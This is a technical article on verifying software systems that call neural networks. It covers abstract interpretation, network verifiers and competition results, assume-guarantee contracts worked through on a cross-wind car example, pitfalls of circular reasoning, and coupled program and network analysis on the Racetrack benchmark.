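# Verifying programs that contain neural networks: joining proofs about code with proofs about learned components

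## Programs that call neural networks, and the tools for verifying each part

Program verification means proving mathematically that a program behaves as it should on every possible run. As early as 1949, Alan Turing proved that a small routine for computing factorials always stops and returns the right number. He proved a lemma about each instruction and then combined the lemmas. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, describes this proof because proofs about neural networks follow much the same style.

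A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. A training procedure sets the function's constants by fitting them to examples. Engineers use networks for tasks that nobody can define mathematically, such as recognising a cat in a photograph, so there is no definition of the intended function to prove the network against, as a proof like Turing's would require. People can still prove narrower properties, for instance that tiny changes to an image do not change its label, or that a robot's controller never commands more than a certain speed.

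Usually an ordinary program prepares a neural network's input, calls the network and acts on its output, and the property that matters concerns the program and network together.

### A car in a cross-wind

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, work through a small example. A car drives along a straight road six metres wide while a varying wind pushes it sideways. A slightly faulty sensor measures how far the car is from the centre line. At every time step a network takes the current reading and the previous one, and returns a change in sideways velocity. Written as a loop that starts from rest in the middle of the road, the system looks like this:

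```
wind, position, velocity, previous = 0, 0, 0, 0
while True:
    wind     = wind + gust()               # gust() is between -1 and 1
    position = position + velocity + wind
    reading  = position + error()          # error() is between -0.25 and 0.25
    velocity = velocity + u(f(e(reading, previous)))
    previous = reading
```

The system property, which the whole system must satisfy, is that `position` always stays between −3 and 3 as long as the gusts and sensor errors stay within their ranges.

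The network, f, sits around the fifth line of the loop, between two helper functions. The embedding e turns program values into inputs for the network. Here it maps each reading from the range −4 to 4 metres onto the range 0 to 1 by computing (x + 4)/8, because networks learn best from inputs on a small standard scale. The unembedding u turns network outputs back into program values. For the car, u returns the network's output unchanged. In ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose networks are the field's oldest test case, the network returns five scores and u picks the advisory with the lowest score.

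Everything else in the listing is s, and the whole system is s(u∘f∘e), where ∘ means "applied after". For the car, s includes a model of the wind and the road as well as the car's code, because the property can't be stated without them. The system is also a closed loop, because the network's output changes the velocity, which changes the position, which determines the network's next input.

### What a program analyser does

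A test runs a program on one set of values. A program analyser, a tool for proving properties of conventional code, works on whole sets of values at once. Take three lines:

```
x = input()      # any number from 0 to 10
y = x + 5
z = y - x
```

Suppose the analyser stores only the lowest and highest possible values of each variable. Then x lies in [0, 10] and y in [5, 15]. To bound z, the analyser subtracts the largest x from the smallest y and the smallest x from the largest y, which gives [−5, 15], even though z is always 5.

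Computer scientists call this method abstract interpretation. An abstract domain is the family of shapes available for describing sets of values, and intervals are the simplest one. At each step the analyser over-approximates, meaning that its result contains every value the real operation could produce and perhaps some it could not. If a property holds for the whole enlarged set, it holds for the program. So [−5, 15] is enough to prove that z stays below 20, but not that z is never negative, although that is true. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* that a failed attempt may only mean that the approximation was too coarse. A richer domain such as polyhedra can record that y − x = 5 and so get z exactly right, but it needs more time and memory.

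An analysis is sound if everything it declares safe is safe under the semantics it assumes (many network verifiers assume exact real numbers, while computers round). It is more precise if it includes fewer impossible behaviours. The interval analysis above is sound but imprecise. Running the three lines on a thousand random inputs is precise but unsound. It collects only values of z that the program can produce, but it would miss any misbehaviour caused by an untested input.

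The car's loop never ends, so an analyser cannot check every pass one by one. Instead, it looks for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every pass preserves, so it always holds. "The position is between −3 and 3" is not enough on its own, because a car at position 0 with a sideways velocity of 100 meets that condition and is far off the road one step later. The invariant has to relate the position to the velocity and the wind, which plain intervals cannot do because they treat each variable separately.

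### What a network verifier does

A network verifier takes a trained network, a precondition P on its inputs and a postcondition Q on its outputs. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the question as

for all x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)).

In practice, the tool searches for a counterexample, an x for which P(x) holds and Q(f(x)) fails. If it proves that none exists, the property holds. In one ACAS Xu property, P is "the other aircraft is directly ahead and closing" and Q is "the advice is not *clear of conflict*".

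The difficulty comes from the network's activation functions. The rest of the arithmetic is mostly multiplying by constants and adding, which is easy to reason about. A very popular activation function, the ReLU, computes max(0, x), so it has two cases: it passes a positive number through and replaces a negative one with zero. For example, the toy network f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) has two ReLUs. For inputs from −1 to 1, interval analysis finds that each ReLU's output lies in [0, 1], so the sum lies in [0, 2]. This is too loose to prove that the network's output stays below 1.5. Splitting the inputs at zero gives a proof. When x ≥ 0, the second ReLU outputs 0, and when x ≤ 0, the first does, so the network's output is at most 1 in both cases.

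With n such units there can be up to 2ⁿ cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, and 2³⁰⁰ is about 10⁹⁰, so no verifier checks every case. A verifier doesn't split a unit if the bounds show that its input never changes sign, and it drops a region if the bounds already prove the property there. This method, called branch and bound, often works well, but nobody knows a way to make it fast on every network, because the problem is NP-complete even for simple networks.

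*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), includes a set of test problems that shows why verifying neural networks can be hard. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester took 100 random logical formulas in yes/no variables, half of which have a satisfying assignment, and built each one into a ReLU network with a single hidden layer. One output reaches 1 when the inputs satisfy the formula, and a second output rules out any input that is not exactly 0 or 1. Finding a counterexample therefore means solving the formula, which is the textbook hard problem of computer science. Four of the competing tools still decided all 100, so a problem that is hard in the worst case is not hard in every instance.

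Verifiers that split cases until they reach an answer are complete, meaning that with enough time they return either a proof or a counterexample. Incomplete verifiers compute bounds without an exhaustive search and may return "unknown". Both kinds can be sound. Complete verifiers are more precise but take longer, and they can time out before reaching an answer.

### How large a network they can handle

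The yardstick is VNN-COMP itself, a yearly competition in which the organisers run every tool on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the regular track. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks, with 3,373 queries between them. The winner, α,β-CROWN, a complete verifier from a team led at the University of Illinois, decided 3,164. Its results on a few of the benchmarks, as Ladner and colleagues report them:

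| Networks | Parameters | Queries | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9–1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

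When ACAS Xu first appeared, some of its queries took days and some never finished. Three tools now decide all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per query. Judging by the table, parameter count also seems to be a poor measure of difficulty. The VGG-16 network has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, yet the winner proved all of its properties, partly because some of those queries let only one pixel vary. The transformers are tiny by current standards and their queries let each pixel change by at most 1/255 of its range, but more than a third of those queries remained open.

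A comparison with SuperSimple, a deliberately plain baseline, shows the value of completeness. SuperSimple searches for counterexamples, computes bounds without any splitting, and then stops. It decided 1,551 queries, with 1,007 counterexamples against the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs against 1,982. The gap is somewhat unfair to the baseline, because the people who proposed several of the image benchmarks had first removed the queries that simple bound computations could settle. Incomplete methods can also handle larger networks. Singh and colleagues ran DeepPoly, a widely used incomplete analysis, on a VGG-16 network with 13.6 million neurons, while the older implementations they compared had stopped at about 968,000. However, the bounds from a finished analysis may still be too loose to prove anything useful.

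An answer of "proved" is much harder to check than a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network on it, and the competition's organizers usually don't know the right answer in advance. SobolBox, one of the 2026 entrants, samples the network and treats the range of outputs it finds as the full range. Its developer describes the resulting proofs as "high-confidence but unsound". On one benchmark of 21 queries, 19 of SobolBox's answers were accepted and two were marked incorrect. Another tool, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200 transformer queries, compared with the winner's 123. That may be a real advance, but the benchmark's designers had filtered out nearly every query with a known counterexample and warned that the benchmark might not expose unsound tools. ACT also gave ten incorrect results elsewhere. Even α,β-CROWN had one incorrect result, on a benchmark with deliberately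 hidden counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none. Its two developers built it in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code.

### Contracts

A proof about the car needs both kinds of tool, because neither can replace the other. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, ordinary software verifiers struggle with the scale and complexity of neural-network code. Interactive theorem provers, in which a person builds a proof that a small trusted program checks, also struggle with scale. Daggitt and colleagues say the largest network verified entirely inside one has a few hundred neurons. A network verifier takes a network and a condition on lists of numbers, and cannot represent a loop that runs forever and includes the road.

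An assume-guarantee contract divides the work. It has an assumption about what the program passes to the network and a guarantee about what comes back. Whoever verifies the program must show that every call meets the assumption, and may then rely on the guarantee. Whoever verifies the network must show that the guarantee follows from the assumption, and may forget about the program. For the car, with x the current reading, y the previous one and c the change in velocity, the contract is:

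if |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25, then |c + 2x − y| < 1.25.

The expression 2x − y is where the car would be one step later if it kept drifting as it did between the last two readings. The contract requires a correction, c, that brings this predicted position to within 1.25 metres of the centre line. If the readings were 1 and then 2, the predicted position is 3, so c must lie between −4.25 and −1.75.

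That contract is in metres, and the network does not take metres. With a and b for the rescaled readings, the network contract, the condition on f alone, is that for a and b between 0.09375 and 0.90625, |f(a, b) + 16a − 8b − 4| < 1.25. So the full argument has three parts:

1. The program s satisfies the system property with any controller that meets the contract in metres.
2. Any network that meets the network contract, once wrapped in e and u, meets the contract in metres.
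3. The trained network f meets the network contract.

Together they give the system property for s(u∘f∘e). The program proof doesn't use the network's weights, so a team that retrains f has to repeat only the last part. Some newer analyses have no fixed contract and instead let the two tools exchange results as they run. Researchers also use "compositional" to describe splitting one large network into pieces and verifying those. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) presents a framework of this kind, CoVeNN, which verified nearly seven times as many problems as leading verifiers in a test on 7 networks and 140 properties.

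The assumption and the guarantee in the car's contract depend on each other, but the reasoning isn't circular because each guarantee supports the assumption at the next time step. The network's guarantee applies only when the sensor readings stay within 3.25 metres, which they do if the car is on the road and the sensor is off by at most 0.25 metres. The guarantee at one step keeps the car on the road at the next, so the assumption holds for the next call. Daggitt and colleagues carry out this induction, over the list of gusts and sensor errors, in the theorem prover Agda.

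## Why analysing the code and the network separately fails

The contract for the car's network limits c + 2x − y, where c is the correction, x is the current reading and y is the previous one. A limit on the size of the correction alone would be easier to write and verify, but the car's arithmetic shows that it would not prove anything about whether the car stays on the road.

### Three contracts for one car

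In *The use of a formal simulator to verify a simple real time control program*, Boyer, Green and Moore (1990) posed the problem with a hand-written controller and gave a machine-produced proof that the vehicle never gets more than three units off course. Daggitt and colleagues replaced that controller with a neural network and gave the vehicle a noisy sensor.

Call the car's last two positions p₀ and p₁. The velocity v and the wind w carried it from one to the other, so p₁ = p₀ + v + w. The sensor's readings at those positions were y and x. The network now returns a correction c (in the program's units, after e and u have done their conversions), and the wind shifts by a gust g. The next position is

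p₂ = p₁ + (v + c) + (w + g).

Since v + w = p₁ − p₀, the velocity and the wind drop out:

p₂ = 2p₁ − p₀ + c + g.

The simplest approach is to assume no contract for the network. The program analyser skips the call to the network and assumes the result could be any value, which is known as havoc. Havoc is sound because the possible values include the network's real output. But if c can be anything, so can p₂, and the proof fails at the network's first output. A more precise program analyser doesn't help. Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, in *Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks*, tried havoc on Racetrack, a benchmark in which a network sets a vehicle's acceleration on a grid map. Even their most precise analysis of the surrounding program could not prove that the vehicle avoids a crash. Havoc is enough only when the property doesn't depend on the network's output.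 For example, if the car's program limited every correction to between −1 and 1, its velocity would change by at most 1 per step with any network.

Suppose a network verifier proves an interval contract under which the correction c is between −11 and 11 whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre. This contract follows from the relational contract, |c + 2x − y| < 1.25, which implies |c| < 1.25 + 2 × 3.25 + 3.25 = 11, so any network that meets the relational contract also meets the interval contract. If the last two positions are on the road, |2p₁ − p₀| is at most 9, and the interval contract guarantees only that the next position is within 9 + 11 + 1 = 21 metres of the centre. That is too weak to prove that the next position is on the road, which ends 3 metres from the centre.

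The figure of 21 follows from what the interval contract allows. A car that has just gone from −3 to 3 in one step is heading for 9. If the network then adds a correction of nearly 11 in the wrong direction and a gust adds 1, the car ends up nearly 21 metres out. The contract allows this because it loses the information about which correction goes with which readings. Christakis and colleagues describe a small case of the same loss. Their program encodes moves as numbers from 0 to 7. If the network can only return 1 or 7, an analyser that stores intervals has to record "1 to 7", which adds five moves that the network never makes.

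A tighter interval doesn't help either. A network that always returns the same number meets every interval contract that includes that number, but no such network can keep the car on the road. If it always returns 0, three gusts of 1 in a row carry the car to 1, 3 and then 6 metres. Imandra, a company that makes a theorem prover of the same name, has rebuilt the original proof and included a deliberately flawed controller. The prover's counterexample for that controller is the same three gusts.

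The relational contract works because it limits the correction relative to the readings. Write the sensor errors as d₀ and d₁, so that y = p₀ + d₀ and x = p₁ + d₁. Substituting into the formula for p₂ gives

p₂ = (c + 2x − y) − 2d₁ + d₀ + g.

The bracketed term is less than 1.25 in size, 2d₁ is at most 0.5, d₀ at most 0.25 and g at most 1. The total is less than 3, so the car is still on the road.

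### From one step to every step

That bound covers a single step and assumes that the last two positions were on the road, but induction extends it to the whole drive. The car starts at 0, at rest, and the first gust moves it by at most 1, so its first two positions are on the road. Whenever two successive positions are on the road, the bound implies that the next one is too. The car therefore stays on the road for any number of steps, as long as the gusts and sensor errors stay within their ranges.

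*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) calls this an infinite time-horizon guarantee and proves it for the car in the theorem provers Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. Automatic tools that compute where a system can be after each step usually cover a bounded period, rarely more than a few hundred steps, so they can't prove this theorem.

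A loop invariant has to use the program's own variables. Leaving the gust out of the formula for p₂ gives position + velocity + wind at the end of a pass through the loop. This sum is between −2 and 2, since 1.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 2. That bound is the main part of the invariant, which also requires the position to be between −3 and 3 and the stored reading to be within 0.25 of the position. The original proof has the same structure. In Imandra's version, where all quantities are whole numbers, the proof lists 13 "good" combinations of the position with the sum of wind and velocity, and the two numbers in each combination add up to between −2 and 2.

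Neither the velocity nor the wind is bounded on its own. After a hundred gusts of 1, the wind is 100 and the velocity has to be close to −100. Plain intervals can't express that the two nearly cancel, so they fail even with the right contract. Both the contract and the abstract domain therefore have to be relational.

The allowance of 1.25 is what the other uncertainties leave. If the sensor could be wrong by d metres, the network's allowance would be 3 − 1 − 3d, which is 1.25 when d = 0.25 and zero when d = 2/3. If the sensor error could exceed 2/3 of a metre, no network could meet a contract of this form.

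The contract is also specific to one system property. Boyer, Green and Moore proved a second theorem, that the vehicle returns to its course if the wind stays steady for at least four sampling intervals. The contract doesn't imply this theorem. A network that always makes c + 2x − y exactly 1 meets the contract, but in a steady wind with a perfect sensor it holds the car one metre off the centre line forever.

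Nor does a network that violates the contract necessarily make the system unsafe. The original controller sees only the signs of the last two positions, so it can't distinguish a car that has moved from 1 to 3 from one that has moved from 3 to 1. The contract requires a correction between −6.25 and −3.75 in the first case and between −0.25 and 2.25 in the second. No controller that sees only signs can satisfy both, yet Boyer, Green and Moore proved theirs safe. (Their proof is for whole-number positions and a perfect sensor, so it doesn't settle how such a controller would do in the noisy version.)

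### Which inputs the network's proof has to cover

Havoc assumes too little about the network. Verifying the network without considering the program is the opposite mistake because, as Christakis and colleagues point out, the analysis then has to assume that any input is possible.

For the car, this means dropping the condition that both readings are within 3.25 metres. The network would then have to match y − 2x to within 1.25 even for readings of a thousand metres, although its inputs were scaled for readings of at most 4 metres. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and far from the training data one linear piece continues indefinitely. An error of 0.01 in the slope of that piece becomes an error of 10 at a thousand metres. A network that ends in a function with a limited range, such as tanh, must fail because y − 2x is unbounded. The verifier would return a counterexample that is genuine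 for the network but can never occur on the road.

The contract's range of inputs is already wider than necessary. If the sensor reads 3.2, it must have read at least 0.2 too high, because the car was on the road. The formula for p₂ then puts the next position below 1.25 − 0.4 + 0.25 + 1 = 2.1, and the next reading below 2.35. So the car never gets two readings of 3.2 in a row, but a network that went wrong only on that pair of readings would still fail the contract. An exact description of the inputs that do occur would depend on the network's earlier outputs, which depend on its earlier inputs. Using the whole square of readings within 3.25 avoids this regress but makes the test somewhat stricter.

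People often verify robustness instead. A network is robust if its answer stays the same, or almost the same, near a known input. A network that always returns 0 is perfectly robust, but it lets three gusts blow the car off course.

Robustness can imply the contract if the network's outputs at the test points are correct and the neighbourhoods around those points cover every possible input. Suppose the network returns exactly y − 2x at each test point, and its output changes by at most 0.4 when neither reading changes by more than 0.25. Over that distance y − 2x changes by up to 0.75, so c + 2x − y stays within 1.15 of zero, which meets the contract. With test points half a metre apart, 13 × 13 = 169 neighbourhoods cover the whole range of readings. Five inputs at the same spacing would need 13⁵ = 371,293 neighbourhoods, and the thousands of inputs in an image would make this approach infeasible.

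Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, build a network contract from such neighbourhoods. They group known inputs that share a correct label into clusters, then use a verifier to try to prove that every input in the region around a cluster gets that label. Starting from 2,662,704 labelled inputs for ACAS Xu, they obtained proofs for 177 regions, ruling out every wrong label in 125 of them and only particular wrong labels in the other 52. In one region, the network outputs *clear of conflict* whenever the absolute differences between the five rescaled inputs and a central point sum to at most 0.28. If each rescaled input spans a range of 1, a region of that size fills about 0.05% of the input space, and 177 of them would fill about 8% at most.

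Păsăreanu and colleagues illustrate their method with a car that must stop within three seconds when a traffic light is red. They conclude that the car stops at red lights by combining two contracts. One guarantees that the car stops in time if the network's label is red, and the other guarantees that every image in a verified region gets the same label as the region's centre. But the second contract does not cover images outside the verified regions, so the conclusion also requires every camera image of a red light to lie in a region labelled red, which the example does not establish.

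### How correct proofs add up to a wrong conclusion

The traffic-light argument relies on an assumption that nobody has shown to hold. It is easy to forget to check the assumption when different people run different tools.

The same thing could happen with the cross-wind car. Suppose the network verifier times out on readings within 3.25 metres, so the team narrows the range to 1 metre and the verifier finds a proof. The program proof is still correct, since it shows that any controller that meets the full contract keeps the car on the road. Both tools have succeeded, but a gust of 1 and a sensor error of 0.25 produce a reading of 1.25 on the first step, and no proof covers what the network does there.

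Even when each side's guarantee discharges the other's assumption, the argument may be circular. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) call this mutual dependence a known source of unsoundness. Take two components that run at the same time, each copying the other's last value:

```
A, at every step:   a = previous value of b
B, at every step:   b = previous value of a
```

A's contract is that whenever b is 0, a is 0 one step later. B's contract is that whenever a is 0, b is 0 one step later. Both contracts are true, but together they don't prove that a and b are always 0. If both start at 1, neither is ever 0. It is circular to argue that a is always 0 because b is, and that b is always 0 because a is.

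The argument lacks a starting point. A sound rule has two premises:

1. Both guarantees hold at the first step, without any assumption about the other component.
2. If both guarantees have held up to some step, they imply both assumptions, and each component then meets its own guarantee at the next step.

By induction, both guarantees hold forever. The copying components satisfy the second premise but not the first. The cross-wind car satisfies the first premise because it starts at rest in the middle of the road. If it started with a velocity of 5, it would be at least 4 metres from the middle after one step, before any network could affect its position.

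The wording of the contracts matters as well. Consider two statements about a whole drive, and call a correction good if it keeps |c + 2x − y| below 1.25:

- Program: if every correction is good, every reading is within 3.25.
- Network: if every reading is within 3.25, every correction is good.

If a network's first correction is 20, both contracts hold even though the car leaves the road. The program's statement is conditional on every correction being good. This correction is not, so the statement is true because its condition fails. The network's statement is conditional on every reading being within 3.25. The car is at least 17 metres out on the next step, so that condition fails too and the network's statement is also true.

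*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) identifies this weakness in contracts of the form "assumption implies guarantee". Such a contract still holds if the system breaks its guarantee first and the environment breaks the assumption later. The paper instead requires the guarantee to remain true at least one step longer than the assumption. Their earlier paper, *Composing Specifications*, describes their general principle for combining contracts as circular and not always valid, and gives conditions under which it is valid. The car's contract does not have this weakness because it applies to each call separately. The two readings at the first call are in range, so a correction of 20 violates the contract at that call, whatever the later readings are.

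Induction over steps works well for proving that something never happens, but it doesn't directly cover promises that something will eventually happen. For example, two programs might each wait for a message from the other before sending one. Each will eventually send a message if the other does, yet neither ever sends one. No single step breaks a guarantee, so a step-by-step check finds nothing wrong.

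Repairing a circular rule can also make it too weak. Namjoshi and Trefler showed in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* that several sound circular rules are incomplete, meaning they can't derive some true properties of a combined system. The paper also gives a circular rule that is both sound and complete. Maier (2003) proved incompleteness using only a few algebraic laws for combining and refining systems, without any notion of computation.

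### The same symbols with different meanings

A proof about the code and a proof about the network may appear to match but describe different things. Vehicle, the contract language that Daggitt and colleagues built, has a tutorial on the cross-wind car. In Vehicle's *Exporting to Agda*, the network takes readings in metres, whereas in the version from the earlier paper it takes readings rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Both versions call the network `controller` and use the limits 3.25 and 1.25.

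An ideal network for the rescaled version computes f(a, b) = 4 − 16a + 8b, which equals y − 2x in metres. Suppose a program passes it raw readings instead. The car is at rest in the middle of the road with no wind, so both readings are 0, and the network returns 4. One step later the car is 4 metres from the centre, off the road.

The difference can be as small as a pair of brackets. Daggitt and colleagues (2026) print the files that Vehicle generates for each theorem prover. The Agda file rescales a reading x as (x + 4)/8. The Rocq file, as printed, omits the brackets, giving x + 4/8. This may well be a typesetting error. If the generated file also lacked them, the Rocq proof about the car could still succeed, since it can use the contract without computing the rescaling, but it would rest on a condition that the network verifier had never checked.

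Number types cause a subtler mismatch. Vehicle's contracts are about real numbers, but Agda's standard library has no standard version of these, so Vehicle translates them into fractions. This is harmless for a ReLU network with fractional weights, because fractional inputs always give fractional outputs. But tanh(1/2) is not a fraction, and Daggitt and colleagues warn that the translation is sound only for networks without such functions. They accept that users have to trust Vehicle as well as the theorem prover, and that a contract could mean different things in the two, but they consider the risk low because Vehicle's language is small. Rounding in computer arithmetic causes a similar mismatch.

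### Lost precision and lost soundness

All these failures lose either precision or soundness:

| Failure | What happens with the car | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Havoc | The next position could be anywhere | Precision |
| Interval contract | The next position is only known to be within 21 metres | Precision |
| Program analysis with intervals only | Wind and velocity seem to grow without cancelling | Precision |
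| Network verified for all inputs | The verifier returns a counterexample at 1,000 metres | Precision |
| Assumption not discharged | The proof covers readings up to 1 metre, and the first reading is 1.25 | Soundness |
| Circular argument with no starting point | The car starts with a velocity of 5 | Soundness |
| Contracts about the whole drive | A correction of 20 violates neither contract | Soundness |
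| Different units under the same name | The network steers a stationary car off the road | Soundness |

Proving robustness around data points leaves gaps between the regions covered. The proof is unfinished if the engineer acknowledges those gaps, but unsound if the engineer treats the regions as covering every input.

Lost precision is easy to notice because a tool fails to finish the proof or returns a counterexample. Finding a better contract or a richer abstract domain can take a long time, but nobody ends up believing anything false. When soundness is lost, every tool still reports success. People can also lose soundness by trying to recover precision, as the team did when it narrowed the range of readings until the verifier finished. Testing won't reliably catch such mistakes. A single simulated drive would expose the mix-up of units, but a network verified only up to 1 metre might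 pass thousands of drives, because it probably behaves much the same just outside that range.

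## Letting a program analyser and a network verifier exchange results

A person wrote the contract for the car's network, working out in advance which readings the program could pass to it and which corrections the program needed back. Neuro-aware program analysis, a method Christakis and colleagues published in 2021, doesn't use a written contract. The program analyser runs as usual until it reaches a call to the network. It then passes the set of inputs possible at that point to a network analysis, receives a set of possible outputs, and continues with those.

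A very small program shows how this can prove something that neither tool can prove alone:

```
speed = 0
while True:
    speed = nn(speed)        # nn(v) = max(0, 3 - v/2)
```

The network here is a single ReLU neuron, e and u leave the numbers unchanged, and the property is that the speed never exceeds 3. With havoc, the speed could be anything after one pass. A network verifier that has to consider every input finds that −1,000 gives 503. Working together, the two tools need only two calls:

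1. The speed starts at 0, and for that input the network analysis returns 3.
2. At the top of the loop the speed can now be 0 or 3, which the program analyser stores as the interval [0, 3].
3. For inputs in [0, 3], the network analysis returns [1.5, 3].
4. That interval already lies inside [0, 3], so another pass would change nothing, and [0, 3] is an invariant.

Such a stable result is called a fixpoint. In some loops the intervals would keep growing for ever, so program analysers also use widening, which replaces a growing bound with a much larger one, often infinity. Widening is sound and makes the analysis stop, but it can lose the bound that the proof needed.

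### What happens at a call

The general rule covers a statement o := nn(i₁, …, iₙ), which runs the network on n program variables and stores the result in o. Let d be the analyser's description of all the states that are possible just before the call. If d is empty, the program can't reach the call and the description afterwards is empty too. Otherwise it is

forget(d, o) ⊓ convert⁻¹(N(convert(project(d, i₁, …, iₙ)))),

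where N is the network analysis and ⊓ means intersection. The steps are:

1. *Project* keeps what d records about the inputs and drops the other variables.
2. *Convert* translates the result into the network analysis's abstract domain.
3. N computes a set that contains every output the network can produce from those inputs.
4. *Convert⁻¹* translates that set back into the program analyser's domain.
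5. *Forget* removes whatever d recorded about the old value of o, because the call overwrites it.
6. The intersection combines what is still true of the other variables with the new bounds on o.

On its own, forget(d, o) is equivalent to havoc. Intersecting its result with another set can only shrink it, so the coupled analysis is at least as precise as havoc at every call.

It is sound because it keeps every state the program can really be in. For any such state before the call, the projection keeps the input values, and so does the conversion, which may enlarge a set but never removes anything from it. Since N is sound, its result contains the network's real output for those inputs, and the conversion back keeps that output. The real state after the call therefore lies in the converted set. It also lies in forget(d, o), which allows any value of o, so it lies in the intersection of the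 two sets.

This argument holds even if the two domains differ. Christakis and colleagues require only that converting a set to the other domain and back gives a set at least as large as the original. N can use abstract interpretation or any other sound method that takes a set of inputs and returns a set containing all the outputs.

However, if N is unsound, the intersection could remove the network's real output, and the program analyser would have no way to notice. *Abstract Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2020) gives an example that shows how easily a network analysis can be made unsound by accident. The paper studies shrinking a network before analysis by merging several neurons into one and giving the merged neuron ranges of weights that cover the originals. The example network has one input x, two hidden neurons that receive x and −x, and three outputs: the sum of the hidden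 neurons, the first one alone and the second one alone. With ReLU neurons, the merged network is a sound replacement. With "leaky" ReLU neurons, which halve negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero, it is not. For x = 1, the original leaky network returns 0.5, 1 and −0.5. In the merged network, all three outputs depend on the same neuron through non-negative weights, so no two of them can have opposite signs, and the merged network's set of outputs misses the real one. The paper works out which activation functions make the merging sound.

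### Where precision disappears

Suppose the network sets the vehicle's acceleration instead of its speed:

```
speed = 0
while True:
    speed = speed + nn(speed)        # nn(v) = max(0, 2 - v/2)
```

The speed goes 0, 2, 3, 3.5 and so on, and never exceeds 4. But if the analysers exchange intervals, they find no bound. After one pass the speed is in [0, 2] and the acceleration in [1, 2], so the next speed can be as high as 4. For speeds in [0, 4] the acceleration is in [0, 2], which allows a speed of 6, then 8, and so on. Every step is sound, but the bound keeps growing because an acceleration of 2 occurs only at speed 0, and the returned interval doesn't record this. The same loss of information made the interval contract useless for the car, though here a tool computed the contract.

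One remedy is to send back an equation relating the network's output to its input. For speeds up to 4, the network computes exactly 2 − v/2. If convert⁻¹ could return that equation and the program analyser could store it, the next speed would be 2 + v/2, which is at most 4. The general rule allows this, but in the implementation that Christakis and colleagues tested, the network analysis returns intervals for the outputs, which the interface turns into a set of possible moves.

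The other remedy is to split the inputs. If the analyser treats speeds from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 and so on separately, it pairs speeds between 3 and 4 with accelerations between 0 and 0.5, which lead to a speed of at most 4.5. Above 4 the acceleration is 0. This proves a bound of 4.5, and narrower pieces bring it closer to 4. But the program analyser's domain must keep the pieces apart, and intervals can't. On Racetrack, merging moves 1 and 7 into "1 to 7" made the proofs fail.

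Christakis and colleagues therefore chose a domain called Boxes, which can represent any Boolean combination of intervals. Examples are "the move is 1 or 7" and "the vehicle is in column 3 with speed 1, or in column 5 with speed 2". The second description excludes a vehicle in column 3 with speed 2, so it keeps some of the link between column and speed. Boxes still can't represent an equation such as a = 2 − v/2 exactly, and a description may need more boxes as the number of possibilities grows. The domain suits Racetrack because positions and moves there are whole numbers, so the possibilities are naturally separate.

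### Looking things up in a stored map

Even with Boxes, the analysis was too imprecise to prove anything about Racetrack, this time because of the ordinary code. The program stores its map in an array and looks up cells to check for obstacles. Many analysers summarise a whole array as one value or a few. With such a summary, any cell might contain an obstacle, so the analyser could never rule out a crash.

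Keeping track of each cell separately doesn't fully solve the problem. The compiler stores a two-dimensional array as one long sequence of cells, so in a map 12 cells wide, row r, column c is at position 12r + c. If the vehicle is in row 2 or 3 and column 4 or 5, it could be in any of four cells. The interval that covers their positions runs from 28 to 41. It contains 14 cells, and an obstacle in any of the ten extra cells is enough to block the proof.

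Christakis and colleagues noticed that the program fills these arrays at the start and never changes them afterwards, so reading from one is like calling a function that never changes. They gave array reads the same treatment as network calls. The conversion lists every combination of row and column that is possible, the special analysis looks up each one, and the second conversion passes the values back. Their example is a short C program:

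```
int arr[] = {0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13};
int idx = *;                        // any value
assume(0 <= idx && idx <= 6);
int elem = arr[idx];
assert(elem < 13);
```

The analyser has established that `idx` is between 0 and 6. The conversion lists each index in that range, the lookups give the values 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and the analyser gets back the interval [0, 8], which proves the assertion. Summarising the whole array as "between 0 and 13" would be too imprecise to prove it. The same technique could help with other programs that rely on fixed lookup tables, such as fast hash functions, and more generally wherever code is too hard for a general-purpose analyser.

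### The Racetrack experiments

Racetrack is a grid with obstacles and goal cells. At each step the program gives the network the vehicle's position, speed, direction of travel, and distances to goals and obstacles. The network chooses an acceleration. The program then moves the vehicle and checks whether its path hits an obstacle. A run ends when the vehicle crashes, reaches a goal or has taken 50 steps.

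The program has about 400 lines of C. The network has four layers, with 14 inputs, 9 outputs and 64 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer. Christakis and colleagues analysed the program with Crab, which works on the intermediate code that the compiler produces from C. For the network, they used two existing tools for checking robustness: DeepSymbol, which combines intervals with linear equations between neurons, and Eran, which they ran with the DeepPoly analysis. They tried 26 variants of the benchmark on three maps.

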